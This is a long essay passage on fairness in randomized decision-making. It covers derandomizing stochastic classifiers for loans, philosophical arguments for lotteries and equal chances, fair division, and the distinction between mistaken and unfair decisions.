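Methods that use knowledge of the distributions can beat the general bound, but they may be unsuitable for treating people alike. Ronald Rivest's method, for example, applies when Alice's and Bob's distributions are uniform over sets of equal size that share one outcome and together cover all the outcomes. With three outcomes, it reduces their chance of disagreeing from 2/3 to 1/2 by having them follow different rules. If their distributions were identical, those rules would make them disagree every time. A bank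 that wants to treat identical applicants alike would have to use the same rule and the same random numbers for both.

### Replacing the lottery with a fixed rule

An institution with a good stochastic classifier can also stop drawing altogether through *derandomization*, which replaces the classifier with a deterministic one that reproduces its overall rates. Cotter and colleagues give several practical reasons for doing this, including that random decisions are hard to test and debug and that some practitioners object to them on ethical grounds. They ask only that rates over large sets of people, such as the share of women accepted, stay about the same, since a fixed rule can't preserve an individual's 0.7 chance.

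The standard method is *thresholding*, in which the institution accepts everyone whose acceptance probability is above 1/2 and refuses everyone else. Cotter and colleagues show that this can badly distort the rates. If every applicant has a probability of 0.51, the stochastic classifier refuses 49 percent of them and the thresholded one refuses nobody.

Thresholding also removes the fairness constraint that the linear program imposed. It turns the lender's probabilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 into 0, 1 and 1, which is the rule that the lender originally wanted and that the Lipschitz condition ruled out. Thresholding is justified if the probabilities are true forecasts, for example of whether an applicant will repay, because it then makes the fewest mistakes on average. But the lender's 0.4 was a compromise between the lender's wishes and the metric, not a forecast.

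*Hashing* keeps the rates closer to the original. A hash function is a fixed formula that turns an input into a random-looking number and always gives the same number for the same input. The institution scales this number to lie between 0 and 1 and accepts the applicant if it is no higher than the acceptance probability. Of many different files with a probability of 0.7, it will accept roughly 70 percent. The only real randomness is in the initial choice of formula, which the institution picks from a *pairwise independent* family. This means that for any two different inputs, every pair of hash values is equally likely.

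When the formula is chosen at random, the results for two different inputs are approximately like two separate draws, while identical inputs always get the same result. If the formula uses only the relevant facts, the two loan applicants always get the same answer. If it also uses their names or application numbers, their files count as different inputs, and their results differ about 42 percent of the time, as before. A bank's system could therefore be fully deterministic and still give different results to applicants with the same relevant facts almost as often as a lottery would.

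Cotter and colleagues prove that hashing reproduces the rates well if the population is spread over many distinct inputs, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of their number. Large blocks of identical inputs cause error that no deterministic method can avoid. If a block makes up a share m of the population and its members have acceptance probability p, then the error on some measure of performance is at least m times the smaller of p and 1 − p.

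This explains why derandomization can't preserve the advantage that *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* found for randomized classifiers. In the example with error rates of one half and three eighths, half of the population has identical features. The better classifier accepts each of these people with probability 1/2, but a fixed rule has to accept or refuse them all.

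Cotter and colleagues tested the methods on six datasets. In one task, they trained combinations of three to five classifiers to find as many true positives as possible, at similar rates for a protected group and the whole population. On new data from law school records, thresholding changed the main performance score by 0.099 and hashing changed it by 0.001. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, hashing changed the score more than thresholding did, by 0.005 compared with 0.002.

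### What orderliness measures

Cotter and colleagues consider good overall rates insufficient and propose a second standard, *orderliness*, which loosely means how smooth and self-consistent a classifier is. A stochastic classifier is the least orderly because it may decide the same file differently at different times. Hashing is consistent for exact copies but may decide differently on two files that differ by a blank space. Thresholding is the most orderly because it applies one cut-off to everybody, and most similar people fall on the same side.

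They conclude that thresholding serves the principle of similar treatment better than fine-grained hashing does. They take similar treatment to mean similar outcomes, and the distributional condition can lead to the opposite conclusion. The lender's stochastic classifier satisfies the condition even though it is the least orderly of the three, while the thresholded version violates it.

Cotter and colleagues propose a compromise that sorts similar inputs into clusters and hashes the cluster instead of the individual file, so everyone in a cluster faces the same threshold. Using fewer clusters increases agreement between neighbours but loosens the guarantee on the rates. They warn that cluster boundaries should be drawn so that people on opposite sides are different enough to justify treating them inconsistently.

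Variable binning, a refinement for classifiers that pick at random from an ensemble, divides each cluster into slices whose sizes match the members' probabilities and assigns one member to each slice. In the task above, it performed as well as hashing with far fewer divisions of the population. It did less well at matching the spread of predicted scores between groups. On a dataset of Wikipedia comments, variable binning shifted that fairness measure by up to 0.18 on new data, compared with 0.01 for hashing.

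Cotter and colleagues also concede that this conflict may disappear where people trust a lottery, since disorderly or even random decisions might then be desirable for fairness. This supports the bank that drew separately for its two applicants, provided that they trusted the draw. It gives less support to hashing, where the bank picks its formula once, perhaps years before an applicant arrives, and every possible file has a fixed answer from then on. An applicant with a probability of 0.7 does not enter a new lottery, although he may not know the result of the old one. In their acknowledgements, Cotter and colleagues thank Nathan Srebro for pointing out that an arbitrary choice is not necessarily better than a random one.

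### Thresholds for everyone and thresholds for neighbours

Wu and colleagues made the conflict precise with their stricter measure of fairness, the probability that a classifier drawn from a family gives two people different decisions.

Pairwise-independent hashing can fail badly. Suppose any number of distinct applicants are very close together, and half have an acceptance probability slightly above 1/2 while the other half have one slightly below. The stochastic classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition. After hashing, however, every pair gets different decisions almost half the time, because the formula makes a separate draw for each applicant, even for the closest neighbours.

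Wu and colleagues call this almost maximally unfair. The description is accurate for a large group, where accepting exactly half creates the most disagreement, and even then only slightly more than half of all pairs have different results. It is too strong for two people alone, since a rule could give them different results every time.

The second method is the shared threshold. The institution draws one number r between 0 and 1, uses it for every decision, and accepts everyone whose acceptance probability f(x) is at least r. Two people get different results only if r falls between their probabilities, so the chance of this is |f(x) − f(x′)|. The method preserves the stochastic classifier's fairness, apart from a small allowance if r has limited precision. It also leaves the expected number of acceptances unchanged.

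The number of applicants accepted can be very different from the expected number. Suppose 1,000 applicants have acceptance probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. With separate draws, the lender accepts about 500 of them, with a standard deviation of 13. With one shared threshold, the expected number is still 500, but every total from 0 to 1,000 is about equally likely, and the standard deviation is 289. The lender might draw a threshold of 0.95, for example, and reject about 950 applicants.

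The third method, *locality-sensitive hashing*, lets neighbours share a threshold and gives different thresholds to people who are far apart. It needs a family of hash functions that put two people in different buckets with probability d(x, x′). A second, pairwise-independent hash then assigns each bucket a threshold. If people lie along a line no longer than 1, as applicants ranked by a scaled credit score do, cutting the line at a random point produces such buckets. The farther apart two people are, the more likely the cut is to separate them.

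The probability of different results follows from considering the two cases. With probability 1 − d, two people share a bucket and a threshold, and their results differ with probability |f(x) − f(x′)|. With probability d, they face different thresholds, and their results differ as often as with separate draws. If f(x) is the smaller acceptance probability, the total is

|f(x) − f(x′)| + 2f(x)(1 − f(x′)) · d(x, x′),

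plus or minus a small rounding error. The second term is never more than half the distance between them. For the lender's applicants a and b, who are 0.3 apart, the result is 0.30 + 2 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.372. They disagree 37 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent under a single threshold and 54 percent under separate draws. Two people at distance 0 always share a bucket and always get the same result.

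The method requires a suitable family of hash functions, which not every metric has, so a regulator might have to replace the metric it considers right with one the method can handle. Wu and colleagues suggest that the buckets need not depend on the same features as the prediction. A bank could then form the buckets from the facts that ought to govern equal treatment and leave out names and application numbers.

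Even with a guarantee for each pair, an unlucky draw can give different decisions to the two members of many pairs at once. Wu and colleagues therefore give an example for a single drawn classifier, starting from one that meets the original condition and using 500 possible threshold values. They state that, with probability at least 3/4, the drawn classifier gives both members the same decision in at least 76 percent of pairs within distance 1/20.

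The proof doesn't quite establish these figures. It shows that the variance of the share of split pairs is no greater than its mean, but the next step, which uses Chebyshev's inequality, requires the variance to be no greater than the square of the mean. Markov's inequality, which uses only the mean, supports 68 percent agreement with probability 3/4, or 76 percent with probability 2/3. The formula for individual pairs does not depend on the faulty step.

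### A thousand identical applicants

The conflict between agreement and steady totals is easiest to see when everyone has the same acceptance probability p. If a bank accepts T out of n applicants, then T(n − T) pairs have different results. More pairs differ when T is near the middle, and fewer differ when the bank accepts nearly everybody or nearly nobody. Let D be the average probability that two applicants get different results. Taking expectations gives an exact relation:

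variance of the accepted share = p(1 − p) − (1 − 1/n) · D/2.

With p and n fixed, any reduction in D increases the variance, whatever method the bank uses, because the relation holds for every coupling. The table applies this relation to 1,000 identical applicants with p = 0.5, where "give or take" means one standard deviation.

| How the bank decides | Pairs with different results | Number accepted |
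|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everybody | 0% | 0 or 1,000 |
| Ten groups of 100, one threshold each | 45% | 500, give or take 158 |
| A separate draw for each person | 50% | 500, give or take 16 |
| A draw for exactly 500 loans | Just over 50% | 500 |

Each applicant has a one-half chance of acceptance in every row, so every row satisfies the Lipschitz condition. The shared threshold also makes applicants equal ex post, because the bank accepts or refuses all of them. However, a bank could hardly plan its lending this way.

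Letting a small share of pairs get different results barely reduces the standard deviation. If the bank lets 5 percent of pairs differ, it falls from 500 applicants to 474. To bring it down to 100, the bank must let about 48 percent of pairs differ, almost as many as with separate draws.

A more sophisticated fixed rule can't solve the problem either. Locality-sensitive hashing puts all the applicants in one bucket because the distances between them are 0, so it behaves like a single threshold. Ordinary hashing does the same if its input includes only the relevant facts. The ten groups in the table must therefore come from something irrelevant, such as the last digit of an application number. The bank can keep its total steady only by using such a digit, or a fresh draw, to separate applicants it regards as the same.

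A more varied population makes the choice much easier. Suppose the 1,000 applicants fall into 100 very different types of ten people each, and everyone still has a 0.5 chance of acceptance. If the bank draws one threshold for each type, identical applicants always get the same answer, and the bank accepts 500 people, give or take 50. Many pairs still get different results, but only pairs of dissimilar people, who have much less reason to expect the same answer.

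Both the shared threshold and the separate thresholds for each type work only if the number of loans can vary. If the bank has exactly 500 loans for 1,000 identical applicants, it must accept some and refuse others no matter how it randomizes.

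## When an equal chance is all that fairness asks

Suppose the bank has money for only one more loan, and both of the identical applicants want it. Half a loan would be useless to either of them. The bank can make their results equal only by lending to neither, but it can make their chances equal by tossing a coin. This case best supports the premise that a person's treatment is his outcome distribution, because the distribution is the only thing the bank can equalise without wasting the loan.

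The idea has a long history in law. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) quotes the judge at his trial, who held that the crew should have drawn lots because lots put people with equal rights "upon an equal footing" and guard against partiality. Of these two reasons, only the first implies that equal chances are valuable in themselves, since any method the crew couldn't rig would guard against partiality.

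### Diamond's coin toss

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967) used a case like this one against a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi considered how a society should rank lotteries over social states, where a state describes everybody's situation. He assumed that individuals and society both follow expected utility theory, which values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results. He also assumed that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. These assumptions imply that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

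Diamond objected to one part of expected utility theory, the *independence axiom*, when society is the one choosing. For any lotteries p, q and r, and any probability α above 0, the axiom states that

society prefers p to q if and only if it prefers αp + (1 − α)r to αq + (1 − α)r.

In other words, adding the same chance of the same alternative to both options can't change which is better. Let p be the state in which the first applicant gets the loan and q the state in which the second does. A society that gives them equal weight is indifferent between p and q. If each is mixed with a one-half chance of p, then p stays the same and q becomes the coin toss. So society must also be indifferent between the coin toss and giving the loan to the first applicant. The weighted sum is also the same for both, since one person gets the loan either way.

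Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives the second applicant a chance and the direct gift doesn't. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* generalises his example and shows that even very weak notions of ex ante fairness conflict with the axiom.

One response is to redescribe the results. "The first applicant gets the loan after a fair toss" and "the first applicant gets it because the manager picked him" could count as different states, and then the axiom no longer requires society to be indifferent. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, leave open whether to do this or to give up the axiom. Redescription keeps the axiom but makes it less informative, since anyone who wants to evade it can include the procedure in the description of the result.

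Epstein and Segal drop the axiom for society but keep it for individuals. They instead require that when society ranks two options equally, but some people prefer one and some the other, society prefers an even coin toss between them to either option. Together with a symmetry condition and some standard assumptions, this makes social welfare a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. A simple example is the product of two people's expected utilities. If getting the loan is worth 2 to each applicant and being refused is worth 1, giving it to one of them outright scores 2 × 1 = 2, while a coin toss scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

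Harsanyi replied in 1975 that lotteries don't make an allocation fairer, and that even if they did, an official lottery would be superfluous because accidents of birth and life history have already randomized people's circumstances. Hardly anybody thinks a government should reassign genes by lot, although genes greatly affect people's prospects. Epstein and Segal agree. They think genes have already been assigned by a natural lottery, so a second one would gain nothing. But they concede that their theory doesn't specify the moment from which to start counting.

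In the bank example, if chances are counted from before birth, a manager who lends to whichever applicant comes first alphabetically has also respected a lottery, since neither applicant chose his surname. A defender of the coin toss therefore has to count chances from a later point. One plausible reason to do so is that neither applicant had any claim to this loan until the bank had it to lend.

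Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that chances have diminishing marginal value, so that a 50% chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. If a 50% chance of a loan were worth 0.6 of a loan, tossing a coin between two applicants would create 1.2 loans' worth of value, while giving the loan directly to one of them would create only 1. They argue that valuing chances this way is rationally permissible, though they say it isn't required. The applicant who loses the toss can agree with them and still put no value on a chance that came to nothing.

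### The loser asks for another toss

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, turned Diamond's example into a puzzle about a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She prefers tossing a coin to giving either child the treat outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then points out that his mother is about to give Abigail the treat, even though she preferred a toss to doing that, and asks whether she shouldn't toss again.

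If the mother tosses again after Benjamin loses, the chances are no longer equal. He had a one-half chance of winning the first toss, and the second toss adds a one-quarter chance. Bradley and Stefánsson calculate that he would have three chances in four overall and his sister Abigail one in four. Their answer assumes that Abigail would not have got a second toss if she had lost. If the mother tosses again whoever loses, both children keep a one-half chance, but the first toss decides nothing and the loser of the second can ask for another toss.

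Benjamin's argument assumes that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, which this literature calls *consequentialism*. Epstein and Segal reject that assumption here and count what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. Suppose the treat is worth 2 and going without is worth 1. If the mother keeps to the result, each child averages 1.5 over the two ways the coin could have landed, and the product of their averages is 2.25. If she tosses again only after Abigail wins, Abigail averages 1.25 and Benjamin 1.75, and the product falls to about 2.19, so she should give Abigail the treat. Trautmann and Wakker (2010) likewise defend fair procedures by appealing to *resolute choice*, which means carrying out a plan made before the uncertainty was resolved.

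Another explanation, which Bradley and Stefánsson consider compatible with their own, is that the winner of the toss now owns the treat. This would explain why the toss settles the matter, but only if everyone understood beforehand what the toss would decide.

On any of these explanations, the decision-maker must settle what heads and tails mean before learning how the coin landed. A bank has not given its applicants equal chances if it looks at the random number before assigning it to an applicant, or reruns the program when a manager dislikes the result, even if its files record equal probabilities.

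### Broome's partial substitute

The philosopher John Broome worked out the best-known theory of why lotteries are fair, in his paper "Fairness" (1990). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some reasons for giving a person a good are *claims*, meaning that we owe it to that person. Other reasons, such as the benefit to everybody else, are not.
2. Fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength, and therefore to satisfy equal claims equally.
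3. If the good is indivisible and there is too little of it, we can satisfy equal claims equally only by giving it to nobody, and there is usually good reason not to waste it.
4. A chance of getting the good is a partial substitute for getting it.
5. So if claims are equal and someone must go without, fairness favours giving each claimant an equal chance.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, explain Broome's theory with two patients who need the same kidney, have waited equally long and are alike in every other relevant way. A hospital that cares only about total benefit can give the kidney to either patient and would see nothing owed to the other. On Broome's view, the other patient still has a claim after the kidney has gone, and a hospital that simply picked the first patient overrode that claim. Need, desert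 and merit can all ground claims, but some claims arise only when there is something to allocate. For example, the best candidate for a job has no claim on a company with no vacancies.

The fourth premise supports the lottery but also limits what the lottery achieves. Broome calls the chance a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. The winner of the toss gets the kidney and the loser gets only the surrogate, so the hospital satisfies two equal claims unequally. The toss is less unfair than a direct choice, but some unfairness remains. Giving the kidney to neither patient would remove it. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's remark that fairness is "perfectly achieved" if all candidates get the same amount, even if that is "none at all". Similarly, a bank can satisfy the definition of Dwork and colleagues by refusing everyone.

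Broome's theory therefore doesn't support the bank's second premise as stated. That premise identifies a person's treatment with his chance, but in Broome's theory a chance of a loan is only a partial substitute for the loan. The theory supports the weaker claim that if the bank is going to give its last loan to one of two equal claimants, it can do nothing fairer than give them equal chances. The loser has no complaint against the bank for tossing a coin, but he is right that he and the winner did not fare equally.

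*Fairness between competing claims* criticizes Broome for making fairness purely a matter of how well one person's claim fares relative to another's, with no requirement to satisfy the claims at all. If fairness does require satisfying them, withholding the kidney is unfair to both patients, and the lottery no longer falls short of a perfectly fair alternative. One can also accept that chances matter but let them decide only between options whose results are equally fair. This still recommends the coin toss when two people have equal claims to one good, but it makes a difference when one claim is stronger.

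### Weighted chances

Broome would give each claimant a chance proportional to the strength of their claim. He argues that if equal claims call for equal chances, it is implausible that a slightly weaker claim should get no chance at all. Suppose one patient would survive the transplant with probability 0.51 and the other with probability 0.49, and that these probabilities measure the strength of their claims. A hospital that always chooses the patient with the higher probability gives the second patient no chance because of a difference of 0.02. A weighted lottery gives them chances of 51 and 49 percent.

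Dwork and colleagues distrusted cut-offs for a similar reason, but Broome also requires that people with stronger claims have better chances.

Proportional weights look much worse when claims differ greatly in strength. The philosopher Brad Hooker imagined a medicine that could save either one person's life or another person's finger. He thought it would be very unfair if a weighted lottery gave the medicine to the person with the injured finger. In Jain and colleagues' version, the two patients have survival probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and once in a hundred draws the kidney goes to the patient it will almost certainly not save. The objection seems to me only partly right against Broome's theory as a whole, because he treats fairness as one consideration among several.

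 A hospital could accept his weights and still decide that a life outweighs the fairness of a draw.

Claims are also hard to measure. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood, whom Jain and colleagues cite, reject the claims framework because nobody can compare the strengths of claims precisely enough to set the weights. Jain and colleagues answer that every basis for allocation, including total benefit, faces the same problem. Wintein and a co-author avoid weighted lotteries by borrowing from apportionment theory, which studies how to divide whole parliamentary seats in proportion to votes. That can work when there are many units to hand out, but with one loan and two equal claims, the formula returns a tie that the bank still needs a way to break.

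### When a model measures the claims

Jain and colleagues add an argument from uncertainty. A model doesn't observe a person's claim. It estimates the claim from what happened to other people with similar records, and the records often fail to separate people. In a census dataset that researchers use for predicting income, 95 percent of people have recorded features that occur among both high and low earners. An institution that always takes the highest predictions turns its estimation errors into certain refusals. (They are also concerned about people whom many institutions refuse at once.)

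Their basic procedure fills the places one at a time. In each round, a person's chance is their claim score divided by the total score of everyone still waiting. With two places and three applicants whose scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the overall chances are about 84, 68 and 49 percent. The strongest claim is two and a half times the weakest, but its chance is only 1.7 times as high, so the chances are not proportional to the scores.

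The formal test that Jain and colleagues name after Broome is looser than his theory. It requires that people with stronger claims have a better chance in each round, and that everyone with a claim have some chance. It doesn't directly require equal chances for equal claims, so a procedure could give two identical applicants slightly different chances and still pass. The procedure above gives identical applicants the same chance because it computes chances from the scores alone.

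Jain and colleagues propose a partial lottery to meet Hooker's objection. An institution with k places might give half of them to the strongest claimants and draw lots for the other half among the next k people. They measure the effect on *utility*, the share of selected people who turn out as the institution hoped. In simulations with known claims, this partial lottery lowered utility by less than 0.05.

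They then used Swiss records from 2003 to simulate the allocation of job-search and training programmes. The aim was to reach people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year, as 44 percent of those without assistance did. Choosing the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk raised the share of such people among recipients to about 63 percent. Allocating half the places by lottery among people near the cut-off lowered that share by 0.8 percentage points.

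Another version trained 11 models on different random halves of the training data. People whom every model put in the top quarter got a place outright. The remaining places went by lottery, with each person weighted by the share of models that selected them. The table compares this with a lottery of the same size around the cut-off.

| Type of model | Places drawn by lot | People in the draw | Utility with no lottery | Lottery where models disagree | Lottery near the cut-off |
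|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 6.8% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 15.0% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 39.0% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

A third version took the places the model would have given to the 20 percent of people with the most unusual records and assigned them by an equal lottery within that group. It randomized 1 to 3 percent of places and lost 0.4 to 0.7 points, which is a lot for so few places.

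Jain and colleagues suggest that the lost utility may sometimes be illusory, because the predictions are uncertain. A difference of 0.2 points could well be noise, but the four points the decision tree loses near the cut-off are harder to dismiss. The small losses are presumably also due to the models' weak predictions. If a model can hardly tell apart the people near its cut-off, choosing among them by lot loses little utility. With a better model, the same lottery would lose more, and uncertainty would be a weaker argument for holding it.

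### Fair chances and unfair results

An example from fair division shows how far the two standards can differ. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (Chen and Long, 2026) describes a rule that picks one of n people at random and gives that person every good. Each person has a 1/n chance of receiving everything, so everyone expects 1/n of the total value by their own estimate, and nobody expects to gain by swapping shares with someone else. The rule is exactly fair ex ante, but one person always ends up with everything.

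When the goods are known in advance, an institution can usually do much better. With eleven identical vouchers and two equal claimants, it can give each claimant five and toss a coin for the last. More generally, Chen and Long cite a proof that one can eliminate envy ex ante and also ensure that, in every possible result, any envy would disappear if one good were removed from the envied person's share. The proof assumes that the value of a collection is the sum of the values of its items. Equal chances therefore excuse giving the eleventh voucher to only one claimant, but they don't excuse an all-or-nothing result when the institution could have divided most of the goods evenly.

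Chen and Long study a harder problem, in which goods arrive one by one and the institution must allocate each immediately and permanently. Earlier work had shown that, by several common standards, no deterministic rule can guarantee any positive degree of fairness in the result. Chen and Long prove that randomizing doesn't help if the guarantee has to hold for every possible result.

The proof turns any random rule with such a guarantee into a deterministic one, which gives each arriving good to the first person on a fixed list to whom the random rule might have given it at that point. The final allocation is one that the random rule could have produced, so it meets the guarantee. The result concerns goods that arrive in sequence, but the reasoning applies equally to the bank's last loan. If the manager gives it to the first applicant, he produces an outcome that the coin toss could also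 have produced. So if the coin toss is fairer, the reason can't be a property that all its possible outcomes share. Harsanyi would take this as a reason to think that the toss isn't fairer, and Diamond as a reason to look at the chances.

Intermediate standards measure how likely a fair result is. For the standard that disregards one good from the envied share, Chen and Long show that no rule for goods arriving in sequence can guarantee any positive degree of fairness with probability above (n + 1)/(2n), where n is the number of people. This limit is 75 percent for two people and approaches 50 percent for many. They obtain a better guarantee for a weaker standard, which compares each person's share, plus one good that went to somebody else, with 1/n of the total value. As the number of people grows, their algorithm brings everyone to at least about 38 percent of that benchmark with a probability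 approaching 1, whereas if the institution allocates each good by a separate, even draw, the expected percentage for the worst-off person shrinks towards zero. Both methods are exactly fair ex ante, but Chen and Long's algorithm coordinates its draws across goods of similar value, so here too the difference comes from the joint distribution.

### Envying a chance and envying a result

Fair-division theorists often define fairness as the absence of envy. *Envy-Free Classification* (Balcan, Dick and colleagues, 2019) applies this definition to classifiers by comparing people's outcome distributions. A classifier is envy-free if nobody would expect to do better, by their own preferences, with another person's distribution. This definition doesn't need a similarity metric, but the institution has to know people's preferences.

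The two applicants with a 0.7 chance of a loan don't envy each other under this definition, which ignores the refused applicant's envy after the draw. An applicant with a 0.4 chance does envy one with a 0.7 chance. Since everybody prefers acceptance, a bank could avoid envy only by giving all applicants the same chance, however different their files. Balcan and colleagues consider this plainly unreasonable and say their definition is unsuitable for loans and for predictions of reoffending. They have in mind cases such as advertising, where people want different things.

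Even there, a person may envy someone else's result most of the time. In one of their examples, with one number filled in, an advertiser wants to show Alice an advertisement that is worth nothing to her, while Bob sees one that would be worth 0.1 to her. The advertiser can remove her envy by showing her a third advertisement, which she values at 1, one time in ten. Her expected value is then 0.1, the same as she would get from Bob's advertisement, and the advertiser's loss is a tenth of the lowest that any envy-free deterministic classifier could achieve. But nine times in ten, Alice sees the worthless advertisement and would rather have had Bob's, so the equal average does little for her unless she visits the site often.

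### Where the defence applies

The case for equal chances assumed that the bank could not lend to both applicants. That may be true of a lender with a fixed fund, but it was not true of the bank that drew separately for each applicant. That bank might have accepted both, so it evidently had money for two loans. It might also have refused both, leaving nobody with a loan that one of them ought to get. An institution that is rationing loans draws a fixed number of winners, as in the draw for exactly 500 loans among 1,000 applicants.

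The people in the draw also need equal claims, or claims that the institution can measure well enough to weight. Applicants for commercial loans probably don't have claims in Broome's sense, since a bank doesn't ordinarily owe anyone a loan. Applicants to a public student loan scheme more plausibly do. In either case, a credit score estimates whether the lender will be repaid, which may have little to do with the strength of the applicant's claim. Jain and colleagues allow that an institution's interests and people's claims coincide only in some allocations, such as those based on merit.

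Finally, the draw must be open and hard to manipulate. Otherwise it loses the protection against partiality that the judge in the longboat case valued, and losers have no reason to believe they had the chance the institution says they had. A lender could publish the probabilities in advance, let an outside body supply the random numbers, and keep a record that applicants can check. The ordinary inconsistency of human officials can't replace such a draw. Jain and colleagues point out that it isn't guaranteed to match people's claims, because social biases often concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalized groups.

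An equal chance is not enough when awarding exam marks, because marks are not inherently scarce. If two students hand in identical scripts, the examiner can give both a B, which is fairer than tossing a coin to decide who gets a B and who gets a C. Medical school places are limited, and some schools have admitted students by lottery. An examiner who grades on a curve, with a fixed number of top marks, makes those marks scarce and would have to justify the curve before arguing that an equal chance at them is fair.

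A platform moderating two identical posts can leave both up or take both down, so equal chances of removal are a poor substitute for the same decision. But space at the top of a feed and time for human review are limited. If moderators can read only a tenth of the appeals they receive, there is a good case for a lottery among equally serious ones, provided that users can't improve their odds by filing the same appeal many times.

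One defendant's prison term doesn't limit the sentences available to another. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their proposal because courts must evaluate each defendant separately and defendants' claims don't compete, so randomizing the outcomes would be unfair. A court might still draw lots for twenty places on a drug-treatment programme if forty equally suitable offenders wanted one. But anyone who defends a lottery over sentences needs an argument that doesn't rely on scarcity.

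## Correct decisions, reasons and arbitrariness

Suppose a public student loan scheme must by law lend to everyone who meets its criteria and to nobody else, and has enough money for all of them. Two people with identical files apply. Like the bank, the scheme computes an acceptance probability of 0.7 from each file and makes a separate draw for each applicant. It accepts the first and refuses the second. The criteria already settle what each applicant should have received, and the scheme isn't rationing loans. If only one loan had been left, a draw between two equal claims might have been the fairest option.

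Because the two files record the same facts, either both applicants qualify or neither does. If both do, the scheme has refused someone a loan he is legally entitled to. If neither does, it has made a loan it had no authority to make. A split result therefore always includes exactly one mistake, although you can't tell from the split alone which decision was wrong.

### What a person is due

In "Noncomparative Justice" (1974), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two kinds of justice. *Non-comparative justice* depends on whether a person received what he was due, given his own rights and deserts. Convicting an innocent man is unjust in this sense even if the court never tries anybody else. *Comparative justice* depends on how a person fared relative to others. A child who gets less pocket money than her equally deserving sister can complain of comparative injustice, even though neither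 was due a particular sum.

If both students qualify, the refused one has both kinds of complaint. He met the criteria, which would be a good complaint even if he had been the only applicant, and the scheme lent to somebody exactly like him. Equal chances show that the scheme did not favour the other student, but this answers only part of the comparative complaint. They have no bearing on whether he should have had the loan. Similarly, a court could not excuse convicting an innocent man by showing that every innocent defendant ran the same risk.

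If neither student qualifies for a loan, the one who was refused got the right decision. He may still resent the other student's luck, but lending to him too would be a second mistake. Comparing the two students isn't enough to determine whether the scheme should lend to both or to neither, because that depends on the lending criteria.

Using the same random number for both students would prevent the comparative complaint but not the non-comparative one. If both qualify, each still has a 0.3 chance of refusal, so the scheme wrongly refuses 0.6 students on average, just as it would with separate draws.

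### An unfair refusal or a mistaken one

Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, build a formal theory on a similar distinction. They imagine that a university rejects a student, who then graduates with distinction from a similar one. Her success suggests that the first university misjudged her. Her claim that it treated her unfairly is much stronger if it accepted a schoolfriend with lower grades and test scores. On their view, a decision about one person can be right or wrong, but it is fair or unfair only in relation to decisions about other people.

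They turn this view into two requirements. First, any decision rule must count as fair if everyone under consideration has the same features, because there is nothing to compare. Second, a breach of individual fairness must leave *finite evidence*, a small set of people whose decisions prove the breach regardless of what happens to everyone else. Two people are enough to prove a breach of the Lipschitz condition.

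Neither requirement fits the student loan case well. The two students have the same features, so the theory treats them as a single point, and any rule counts as fair between them by definition. The theory therefore can't express the refused student's comparison with the other student. This is harmless for deterministic rules, which always give identical files the same outcome, but a stochastic classifier can give them different ones.

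Evidence of unfairness is also harder to obtain when a procedure decides by chance. If the university's procedure were deterministic, the schoolfriend's acceptance would be persuasive evidence, because the university would have to explain why it treated the two students differently. The distributional definition instead compares their probabilities of acceptance, and applicants see only results. If both students had a 0.7 chance, the probability that the scheme would accept the schoolfriend and refuse the other student was 0.21. If a biased scheme gave them chances of 0.9 and 0.4, that probability was 0.54. The split is therefore about two and a half times as likely under the biased scheme, which might justify an inquiry but proves very little. To show a breach, the refused student would need the scheme's records or many more pairs like this one.

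Ben-David and colleagues also think that a definition of individual fairness should identify who was mistreated, and they fault Dwork and colleagues for leaving this out. The Lipschitz condition is symmetric, so when two people's chances are too far apart, it doesn't show whether one was too low or the other too high. Ranking the outcomes by preference doesn't resolve this, because everyone prefers a loan to a refusal, even when the loan is the mistaken decision.

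### Bad procedures that pass

Passing a test is evidence of fairness only if fair procedures are more likely to pass than unfair ones. For people at distance 0, every fixed rule that uses only the relevant facts passes. The scheme could show that identical students had equal chances even if it had tossed a coin for everybody. The rest of the condition, which governs people who are similar but not identical, rules out some procedures but allows many that are plainly bad.

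Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, describes a college admissions system that recommends rejecting every applicant. In a second example, the designers of a system that scores people's risk of reoffending first make it individually fair, then raise everybody's score by the same large amount for no reason. Similar people still receive similar scores, but everyone looks more dangerous than the evidence supports. Similarly, a bank could take a fair set of loan acceptance probabilities, all of them at least 0.2, and subtract 0.2 from each. The differences between applicants' probabilities would not change, so the bank would still satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

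A defender could say that these applicants suffered a wrong other than unfairness. Fleisher has several replies. On John Rawls's influential view, justice is fairness, so the two are hard to separate. Many accounts of fairness also require that people's treatment be justifiable to them, and nobody could justify these systems to the people they harm. Finally, a definition of fairness that permits such systems would be less useful for making machine learning more ethical.

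Ben-David and colleagues would presumably classify the universal rejection as many mistakes, since no applicant fared better than any other. Their disagreement with Fleisher is partly about the word "unfair". Whether or not that word applies, the college wronged the applicants it should have accepted, even though its decisions satisfied the Lipschitz condition.

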